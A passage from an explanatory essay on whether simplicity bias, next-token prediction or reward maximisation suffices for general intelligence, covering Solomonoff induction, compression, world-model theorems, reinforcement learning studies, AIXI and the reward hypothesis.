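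The method also depends on the *reference machine*, the computer or language in which we measure program length. Programs in any general-purpose language can be run in any other using a translator of fixed length, so measured complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant. But that constant may be larger than the whole dataset. One could design a language in which the shortest program is "ten 1s, then 0 forever". Familiar languages also differ in which rules are simple to express. "Round down to the nearest ten" is very short in ordinary code, but a learner biased toward low-degree polynomials would do terribly at it.

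Sterkenburg adds that the guarantee holds because the predictor gives *some* weight to every computable hypothesis. Different positive weights would also converge, including weights that favoured some long programs over shorter ones. So Solomonoff's theorem supports considering every computable hypothesis much more strongly than it supports preferring simple ones.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to solve the problem of the reference machine by letting the predictor consult all the information its user already has. A program then counts as short if it is short *given* that information. For example, someone with an internet connection can point to the text of *Hamlet* in a few characters instead of having to write out the play. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this one only if the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data.

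This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary, but it gives up on a single bias for all learners. Two learners with different libraries will prefer different generalisations, although they share a method for turning background knowledge into a preference. The predictor also needs unlimited computing power. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to predict accurately. The guarantee is only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

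### Do neural networks prefer simple rules?

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, so they had enough capacity to memorise them. Yet the same networks, trained on the correct labels, did well on new photographs. Many rules must have fitted the correct labels, including ones that would fail on new photographs, so something made the networks learn one that generalised.

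Goldblum and colleagues think one inductive bias, a general preference for simplicity, serves data of very different kinds. They tested this on convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images, using tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small picture in which each pixel stood for one column. The networks still predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated and the networks' built-in assumptions about images were therefore useless.

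To see whether simplicity could account for this, the researchers used a formula that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data:

gap ≤ √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is the size of the compressed model in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. With 99% confidence, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits and is trained on a million examples will have an error rate on new data at most 6 percentage points higher than on its training data. For the networks trained on tables, the limit was close to their actual error.

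Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than the small ones did. GPT-3 may have learned this preference from its training text, but untrained copies of GPT-2, with random parameters, also produced simple strings of ten symbols far more often than complicated ones. Simplicity in this last test meant repetition, as in 0101010101, so the result shows that some bias is present before training, but a much narrower one than Solomonoff's.

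Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the built-in bias more directly. (Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple explanations.) They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded which true-or-false rule it computed. They estimated each rule's complexity, K, by how well a standard compression algorithm could shrink its table of answers. The probability of getting a rule fell roughly as 2^−K. There are about 2^K rules of complexity K, so the bias cancels out the growth in their number. Without it, a random network would almost always compute a complicated rule, because there are far more of them.

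To explain why random parameters would produce simple rules, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues. In a wide network, a disproportionately large share of the possible parameter settings produce rules that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random search is likely to find one of these rules. Training may strengthen this preference. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's parameters small, as engineers often do, already strongly favours short programs. But it isn't clear how far ordinary training methods favour short programs in general. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does a limited amount of computation per input, which rules out many short programs that take a long time to run. Letting a model write out its reasoning loosens this limit.

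### Why would simplicity help?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, argued in 2025 that good generalisation needs only a flexible model, training that fits the data, and a preference for simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply that this explanation has a gap. A theorem from older learning theory links simplicity to good generalisation, but it concerns simple *classes* of models. If a learner can choose only from a small class, such as straight lines, its errors on the training data are a reliable guide to its errors on new data. Wilson and others appeal to the simplicity of the *individual* model that training selects from an enormous class, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that.

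The formula that Goldblum and colleagues used is not such a theorem, because it gives a useful limit only when a compressible model fits the data, and it doesn't guarantee that one will. Why compressible models fit real data still needs explaining, and Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three answers. The first is that the world itself is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. The second is that scientists and engineers collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns to find. The third is that each domain has its own kind of regularity. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that networks succeed on photographs because photographs have particular statistical properties that networks can exploit. If the third answer is right, "simplicity" may be one name for several different biases.

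Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a more exact version of the idea by comparing networks with an ideal compressor. The compressor minimises the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's mistakes. Suppose "grass in the background means cow" takes 100 bits to state and is wrong 5% of the time, while a rule about the animal's shape takes 1,000 bits and is wrong 1% of the time. Correcting mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per picture with the first rule and 0.08 with the second, so the shape rule needs fewer bits in total after roughly 4,400 pictures. In their experiments, which used partly artificial data, networks switched from simple features to complex ones in the same order as the ideal compressor.

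This result is more informative than a general correlation with simplicity, because the theory predicts which features a network will use as its data grow. It also predicts when preferring simple features will cause errors. A network trained on few pictures will use grass to identify cows, and fail when shown a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a bias against simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem took evolution millions of years to solve, a trivial solution is probably a shortcut that won't work elsewhere, so the paper proposes using a small, weak network to detect such shortcuts. Kasetty and colleagues found cases where more data led networks to pick up complex, unreliable cues, and where limiting the data prevented this.

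### Learning a bias from related tasks

A learner doesn't have to start with the right bias if it can acquire one. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analyses a learner that faces many related tasks, such as recognising each letter of an alphabet. Ignoring small shifts and rotations, for instance, helps with every letter. The learner searches several sets of possible rules for a set that contains a good rule for every task it has practised. Baxter proved that with enough practice tasks, the chosen set will probably also contain good rules for new tasks from the same source.

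For neural networks that learn shared features, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

a + b/n

where a is the number a task would need if the learner already had the right features, b reflects how many sets of features it must choose between, and n is the number of tasks. Let a be 20 and b be 10,000, and ignore the constant of proportionality. A learner with a single task needs 10,020 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 120 for each, and with 10,000 tasks only 21. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a program learned from 400 Japanese characters how to judge whether two images were similar, and then used that fixed measure to learn 2,600 characters it had never seen.

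This may be how people learn some things from one or two examples. But the new tasks have to resemble the old ones, and the learner still needs a starting bias, namely the sets of rules it can choose between. Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, shows how this can go wrong by imagining an agent trained to follow driving directions from teachers who sometimes assume that parallel streets meet. The agent would learn to check its teacher's geometry before setting off, which wastes time in any real city. Hansen concludes that an AI meant for human tasks should train on tasks like those that people face, and accept that it will do badly in worlds that don't exist.

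### How much bias does a task need?

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose a way to measure how much help a learner needs beyond its data. They start with a very broad set of possible rules and keep those that fit the training examples. The *inductive bias complexity* of the task is

I = −log₂ (the share of those rules that also do well on new cases)

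The forager has four rules left, and only one is right about both untried berries, so she needs −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits, of bias. If she only has to be right about at least one of the berries, three of the four rules will do, and she needs −log₂(3/4), or about 0.4 bits.

Real tasks require far more inductive bias, mainly because inputs can vary in many independent ways. If a task has two dimensions and the learner has to distinguish ten levels of each, there are 100 combinations. Doubling the number of levels raises that to 400, while keeping ten levels but going from two dimensions to ten raises it to 10 billion. Boopathy and colleagues estimated that recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, takes more inductive bias than recognising handwritten digits, and that acting with a partial view of one's surroundings takes more than acting with a full view. They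 also estimated that learning new categories of simple images from a few examples each takes more than sorting complex photographs with plenty of examples.

These estimates depend on the initial set of rules and on strong simplifications, and Boopathy and colleagues intend them to show trends rather than exact amounts. The measure also doesn't show whether one bias would suit every task, because it gives only the amount of bias each task needs. Two tasks that each need a million bits might need the same bits or entirely different ones.

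### One weak bias or several strong ones

The argument for several specific biases is that they reduce the data a learner needs. The guarantee described earlier allows Solomonoff's predictor to fall behind a specialist by about as many bits as the specialist's program contains. If that is a million bits, the loss is negligible for a system that reads a trillion words. But a child couldn't learn a new word after hearing it three times with a loss that large, so she must already have narrower expectations about what words mean, whether she was born with them or learned them from earlier words.

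The usual bias of neural networks also appears to suit some data better than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who traced the preference for simplicity to a standard component of networks and found it close to ideal for classifying images but poor for other tasks, including learning from tables. This is consistent with the airline delay experiment, because Goldblum and colleagues showed only that an image network can learn a lot from a table, and a method with a more suitable bias might still learn more.

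However, engineers have repeatedly gotten better results by building in fewer assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that convolutional networks replaced systems with hand-designed visual features, and that networks with even weaker assumptions about images then largely replaced convolutional networks. Larger datasets helped make this possible. Boopathy and colleagues found that some transformers had more useful bias for ImageNet than convolutional networks did, even though transformers place looser restrictions on what they can learn. So a system with fewer built-in rules doesn't necessarily have a weaker bias.

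A single learner can also contain several biases and choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large transformer, which did better on big ones, and added a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset. They also calculated that if one tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picked the one with the best score, that score would be within 3.4 percentage points of the model's true accuracy, with more than 99% confidence. Nobody would test that many models in practice, but the calculation shows that choosing among a great many biases takes little data, provided that a good one is among them.

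The most plausible view is that a weak preference for compressible rules helps neural networks in many domains, and that stronger biases, built in or learned, account for much of their success when data are scarce. No one has shown that people share the networks' version of this preference. If they did, it would help explain how they generalise, but not what they try to achieve with their predictions. Two foragers with the same bias will agree that an untried red berry is probably sweet, but one may pick it because she is hungry while the other leaves it because she wants sour berries for jam.

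## Is learning to predict enough?

Both foragers need to predict which berries are sweet, whatever they want the berries for. Language models are the best evidence of how far a system can get by learning to predict. A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *next-token prediction*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code.

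### Why better prediction means a shorter code

The objective is to lower the *loss*, which is the average negative log probability of the tokens that came next:

loss = −(1/n) × [log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Suppose a weather diary uses two symbols, D for a dry day and R for a rainy one. A forecaster who gives D a probability of 75% every day loses 0.415 bits on each dry day and 2 bits on each rainy one. If three quarters of the days are dry, she loses an average of 0.81 bits a day. A forecaster who always gives D a probability of 50% loses 1 bit a day. If the weather matches the previous day's 90% of the time, a forecaster who gives "no change" a probability of 90% loses an average of 0.47 bits a day.

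These losses are also the lengths of codes. A method called arithmetic coding starts with a line from 0 to 1 and gives each symbol a stretch as long as its probability. Each new symbol then selects part of the current stretch. To send the diary, one transmits just enough binary digits to specify a point in the final stretch. These are the codes for two days, using the 75% forecast:

| Days | Stretch of the line | Code |
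|---|---|---:|
| D, D | 0 to 0.5625 | 0 |
| D, R | 0.5625 to 0.75 | 101 |
| R, D | 0.75 to 0.9375 | 110 |
| R, R | 0.9375 to 1 | 1111 |

Likely diaries get long stretches, which take few digits to specify. Rounding adds at most about 2 bits to a message of any length. A diary of 1,000 days therefore takes about 811 bits with the 75% forecast and 469 with the "no change" forecast, if the recipient has the same forecaster. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that lowering a language model's loss is therefore the same as improving it as a compressor.

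The reverse holds only for some compressors. The codes in the table are in the same alphabetical order as the diaries. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that any efficient compressor that preserves order in this way can be turned into an efficient next-token predictor that is at least as good. Other compressors may be useless for prediction. For example, each entry in a file might give the product of two enormous prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A compressor can store only the primes and multiply them to restore the product. A next-token predictor sees the product first, so it would have to factor it to predict the primes, and no one knows a fast way to do that. The paper also proves that such cases exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe. The common claim that intelligence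 is compression therefore needs qualifying, because how hard data are to predict can depend on the order in which a learner sees them.

### Why predicting text might teach many skills

Grammar is enough to predict some tokens, but others require knowledge or calculation. A model can't reliably predict what follows "17 × 24 =" without multiplying or having memorised the answer. Predicting the next move in a record of a chess game requires some understanding of chess, and predicting a French translation that follows an English sentence requires some understanding of French. The web contains all of these and much else. Whenever a model lacks a skill that the text depends on, its loss is higher than it could be, so training favours changes that provide the skill. A model with the lowest possible loss would assign every continuation its true probability, much as Solomonoff's ideal predictor eventually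 would.

In 2023 Delétang and colleagues tested how widely a predictor's abilities extend by using language models to compress small greyscale patches of photographs and short pieces of recorded speech, without further training. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, shrank the pictures to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard format designed for pictures, shrank them to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard format designed for sound, shrank the speech to 30.3%.

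These figures leave out the size of the model. Counting the 7 billion parameters of another model, Llama 2, as part of the compressed file would make the file about 14 times larger than the original data. On the same test, small networks trained only on Wikipedia made the pictures about twice as large. They had the same objective as Chinchilla, so the objective alone can't explain Chinchilla's breadth, which must have come partly from its size or its much more varied training text.

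Training data needn't resemble the test if a model can learn from it how to pick up new patterns. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that trained only on artificial data and then read Wikipedia in six languages. At first it needed 8 bits per byte, the same as guessing at random. After a million bytes it needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. For comparison, *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 2.58 bits per byte on Wikipedia text for gzip, a common compression program, and 0.85 for methods based on transformers. Differences between the languages are hard to interpret, because a Hindi or Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Still, the model had found a good deal of structure in languages it had never seen. But a model that predicts Hindi text well can't necessarily answer questions in Hindi.

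### Does a lower loss mean more ability?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model used to compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers. The fewer bits a model used, the higher its average score tended to be. The relationship was almost a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93, and scores were typically about 3 percentage points off the line. The link was weaker when the text didn't match the skill, for example when they used code to predict scores on general knowledge. They tested only models that had not been trained further after next-token prediction, and only on short inputs.

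This correlation doesn't prove that better prediction causes the skills, since larger models and better data could improve both. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites stronger evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same loss had the same skills, even if they differed in size and design, while models trained on different data could have the same loss but different skills. The paper also cites Lourie and colleagues' finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably as models grow.

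In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated Huang's comparison with several newer programming models and found no clear correlation. They then used tests that covered more programming languages and included explaining and repairing code, and they briefly trained every model to write its answers in a standard format. A strong relationship reappeared, but equal savings in bits now multiplied the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points.

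The relationship is also less reliable between models that are nearly equal. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in how strongly training pulled their parameters towards zero. The model with the lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but sometimes did worse. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared six ways of training small models. The model with the lowest loss was not always the best on other tasks, although loss predicted scores well across all 90 saved versions of the models, with a correlation of about 0.87.

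One reason is that loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Each mistake adds about 10 bits of loss, so its average loss is 1.0 bits. Another model is right only 80% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 80%, so its average loss is lower, at 0.72 bits. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off. Choosing models by loss will favour a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen enough to offset the larger penalty for its mistakes.

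Average loss can also hide rare failures. If only one token in a million depends on some skill, and a model without the skill loses 10 extra bits each time, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits. Small errors also matter more in long answers. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right has only a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that does better than average loss at predicting success on such tasks. It is the probability that the model has badly underrated an answer drawn from the data:

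Cov_N = P[ p_data(answer) / p_model(answer) ≥ N ]

Coverage can be measured by how often a model gives an answer at most a hundredth of the probability the answer has in the data. If this is rare and the data contain good answers, generating roughly 100 answers and picking the best will usually produce a good one. When Chen and colleagues trained networks to find routes through graphs, coverage sometimes got worse even as the overall fit to the data kept improving.

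Their main theorem is more favourable to next-token prediction. It shows that coverage can improve with fewer examples than a low total loss requires, and that it need not get worse as answers get longer. So a model may be able to produce good long answers even when its total loss on them is large. But the training data must contain good answers to the task at least some of the time. A model trained only on failed proofs, for example, may learn them all and still be unlikely to produce a correct one.

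### What must an agent that reaches many goals have learned?

A theorem about tasks with many steps starts from competence and works back to what the agent must have learned. A *world model* is an internal model that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because an agent can look at the world itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have one. They made these assumptions:

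- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which state it is in. It has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

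Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then work out an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 50%, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate will be within 7.5 percentage points of the truth. If n is 1,001, it will be within 2.4 points.

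The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities in its environment. Suppose a robot has a sticky button that works 70% of the time. It must press the button 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the button works at most k times or that it works more than k times. A competent robot chooses "more than 20" when k is 20 and "at most 90" when k is 90. Its choice switches when k is near 70, which shows roughly how often the button works. Repeating this for every action and state gives a complete model of the environment.

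Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered accurate models even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The errors shrank as the agents became able to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. But Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is concerned only with what happens immediately after its next action, its behavior may reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities, even if it always acts perfectly.

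The theorem applies however the agent learned, because the proof uses only the agent's behaviour. The agent could have been trained to predict its surroundings, rewarded for reaching goals, or given a table listing the right action for every situation and goal. Even the table would contain a world model in this sense. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. So it gives good reason to think that general agents need predictive knowledge, but it doesn't show that training a system to predict will produce a general agent. An agent needs a goal and a way of choosing actions as well as a model of its environment, and a system trained on text has mostly learned from people's actions rather than its own.

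### Errors that come from the objective

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a planning task that models learn poorly from next-token training, although the solution is simple. Suppose two paths lead away from point 5. One goes 5, 8, 2, 9 and the other goes 5, 3, 7, 1. A model gets a shuffled list of the connections and has to write the path from 5 to 1. It could do this by tracing the path backwards from 1.

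During training, however, the model is given the correct beginning of each answer while it learns to predict the next token. After "5, 3", it can find 7 by looking for the connection that starts at 3, without considering where the path ends. Only the first step, from 5 to 3, requires looking ahead. Once the model has learned this shortcut, the later steps no longer train it to look ahead, and the first step alone is too hard to learn from. When tested, the model has to guess which path to take. Both Transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, failed in this way.

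This objection is more serious than the familiar one that small errors accumulate in long answers. If a model has learned a good plan but makes a mistake while writing it out, a program can check each step and go back. Here the model hasn't learned to plan. Any sequence can in principle be predicted one token at a time, so the failure comes from what the model learns in training, not from a limit on what a next-token predictor could represent.

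Changing what the model predicts can solve the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success training models to predict several tokens at once without seeing the beginning of the answer, though *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) found that models could reliably solve the task when trained to predict missing tokens from those on either side. Both methods still train models to predict, so the results are evidence against always predicting from left to right, not against prediction in general. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) go further and propose training a system to predict the next reusable operation, such as comparing two things or retrieving a fact, but their proposal is mainly theoretical so far.

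Other errors reflect how common an answer is in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that next-token training would make models more accurate when the correct output was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. When they asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding steps are the same for both. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that the reasoning model o1 did much better on many such tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was likely.

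### What does later training add?

In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A model with only this training is called a *base model*. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since either can follow a question on a web page. Developers therefore train it further. In *instruction tuning*, it learns from examples of requests and good responses that developers have chosen, usually still by predicting the next token. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes complete answers and the learning algorithm makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward may come from a second model that estimates what people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works.

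The leading models have had all of this training, so their abilities aren't evidence that learning to predict is enough on its own. The boundaries between the stages are also unclear, because some developers include instructions and responses in the pre-training text, as Xuyang and colleagues note.

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or draws out those it already has. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, which gives it an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90%, users will see a large improvement, but the base model could already find the solution.

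In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further using rewards for automatically checked answers. The trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. The training had apparently made good answers more frequent while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve.

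Xuyang and colleagues report a simple case of drawing out an ability. One small programming model gave 136 empty answers on a benchmark before brief training in format, and only one afterwards. The researchers chose training examples that they believed the models had already seen, so the improvement probably reflects little new knowledge of programming.

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported evidence for the other side. They ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and on more varied problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Another study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), used artificial tasks to control what the model had seen before. It found that reinforcement learning extended what the model could do only when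 pre-training had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond the model's current ability.

These results are compatible if the outcome depends on the base model and on the problems chosen for practice. Counting successes over many attempts can also make base models look more capable than they are, because a correct final answer may be a guess. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including it.

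The difference between adding an ability and drawing one out matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model finds out whether it succeeded only at the end. If it gets each step right 2% of the time, it will never finish in practice, even though it is capable of every step. At 90% per step, it will finish about one time in eight. Reinforcement learning that only made existing skills more reliable could therefore produce a system that completes tasks its base model never would in practice. The training still needs some early successes, because a model that never earns a reward gets no signal about what to change.

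## Is maximising reward enough?

Developers of language models usually introduce rewards only after a model has learned to predict text. *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and two colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, gave reward a much larger role. It proposed that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities we call intelligent can all arise in the service of one goal, collecting as much reward as possible.

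### How one reward could produce many abilities

The main example in "Reward is Enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To eat well all year, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember those places and bluff other squirrels that might steal the nuts. It doesn't need separate goals for seeing well or remembering well. In a world this complicated, those abilities increase the reward an animal can get, so an animal that is good enough at getting reward will have them.

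Silver and colleagues apply this argument to one ability after another. Engineers usually train a vision system to label pictures correctly and count every error alike. But mistaking a crocodile for a log matters much more when an animal is swimming, and turning its head to check uses energy. A reward can reflect both facts. Predicting text teaches a system a lot about grammar and meaning, but people also use language to get things done, as when a salesperson adapts her words to the customer. Other agents are part of the environment, so an agent with the social skill to anticipate them will usually get more reward. Silver and colleagues extend the argument to general intelligence because an animal that lives a long time in one varied environment has many different subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing.

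"Reward is enough" draws its evidence mostly from games. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and struggled to combine their solutions. DeepMind's AlphaZero got a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 until then, and learned all the parts of the game together.

Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects might eventually need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. So the hypothesis doesn't require intelligent beings to share a drive. The squirrel and the pebble collector have different goals, and all they share is that each maximises a reward.

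The argument is weakest where it moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will actually learn. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might gather more by starting a company, but if it walks the beach with a bucket, it may never discover this. Squirrels have long needed food in the same world as people, yet they haven't learned algebra. Silver and colleagues say that every agent has a limited capacity, so one could answer that a squirrel's brain and body limit what it can learn. But then reward and a rich environment don't explain why people became so much more general than squirrels.

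### An explanation and a way to build AI

*Reward is enough* makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, its hypothesis, is that we can understand all intelligent abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This explains what the abilities are for but leaves open where they came from. For example, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn, so that skill must have come from evolution.

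"Reward is Enough" also makes a conjecture about building AI, that a powerful agent learning by trial and error to increase its reward would, in a complex enough environment, become generally intelligent in practice. The conjecture could fail even if the paper's hypothesis is right, for example if finding the necessary abilities took as many trials as evolution had. Engineers could also build such an agent and learn little about intelligence in animals such as squirrels.

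Silver and colleagues write that intelligence "can be understood as" serving the maximisation of reward, which is only a claim about how to describe it. Elsewhere they say that reward is enough to *drive* intelligent behaviour, which is a claim about sufficiency. They offer little evidence that intelligence in people or animals actually comes from maximising reward.

"Reward Is Enough" argues that prediction alone can't be enough, because an agent also needs a way to choose actions, and that learning from human examples would be limited mostly to what people already do.

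### What a reward maximiser calculates

A reinforcement learner usually tries to maximise its *expected discounted return*:

J = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ the one after that, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a squirrel can eat a nut now for a reward of 1, or bury it and have an 80% chance of finding it ten steps later, when it will be worth 2. With a discount factor of γ, burying it has an expected return of 1.6 × γ¹⁰. If γ is 0.9, that is 0.56, so the squirrel should eat the nut. If γ is 0.99, it is 1.45, so the squirrel should bury it. The discount factor is therefore part of the agent's goal, and a squirrel with a lower one benefits less from a good memory.

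Marcus Hutter, who later wrote *Universal Intelligence* with Legg, described an ideal reward maximiser in 2000. His agent, AIXI, combines Solomonoff's predictor with reward. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_q 2^(−length of q)

Here m is the last step that AIXI plans for, each e is an observation together with its reward r, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest value. The sum on the right runs over every program q that would produce all the observations and rewards up to step m if AIXI took the given actions, and it gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff's predictor does. AIXI thus takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will choose as well as possible at every later step. It may try an unfamiliar lever even if a familiar one gives a high reward, because what it observes could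 improve its later choices.

No computer can run AIXI, since none can run Solomonoff's predictor. AIXI also depends on the language used to measure the length of programs, and this causes more trouble for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it expected, but an agent that expects disaster from an action won't take it, and so may never find out that it was wrong. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, with an unfortunate choice of language, AIXI can stick to almost any routine that keeps earning it some reward.

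AIXI is the clearest case for the view that reward is enough in principle, but its design combines reward maximisation with a predictor. Without the predictor, it could not determine which actions lead to reward, so even this ideal agent rests on two principles.

### Which goals can a reward express?

The reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising some reward, is older than the reward-is-enough hypothesis and concerns goals rather than abilities. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, stated it in 2004. The two hypotheses are independent. Even if some goals can't be expressed as rewards, maximising a reward might still make an agent intelligent.

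Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories. They ask when a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the agent's latest experience, can reproduce that ranking. It can do so if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
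|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects compare as better, worse or equally good | Pursuing both justice and happiness while holding that neither compares with the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into A and B doesn't change their order | Making as many deliveries as possible while keeping average breakages under a limit |
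| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any extra risk of a crash, however small, to save time |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same experience before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting to do the opposite of whatever one did yesterday |

The delivery goal shows how a sensible aim can violate a condition. Suppose a robot may break at most one dish a day on average. Under plan A it makes 10 deliveries and breaks one dish a day. Under plan B it makes 12 but breaks two, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning between the chosen plan and a quiet day with 5 deliveries and no breakages. The robot then averages 7.5 deliveries and half a broken dish with plan A, and 8.5 deliveries and one broken dish with plan B. Plan B is now within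 the limit, so it is better.

If a ranking meets all five conditions, the value of a history obeys

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is one step of experience and h is whatever follows. When γ is the same for every step, this unrolls into the discounted return. The first four conditions alone still guarantee a reward of some kind, but it may depend on everything that has ever happened to the agent, which makes it much harder to learn from.

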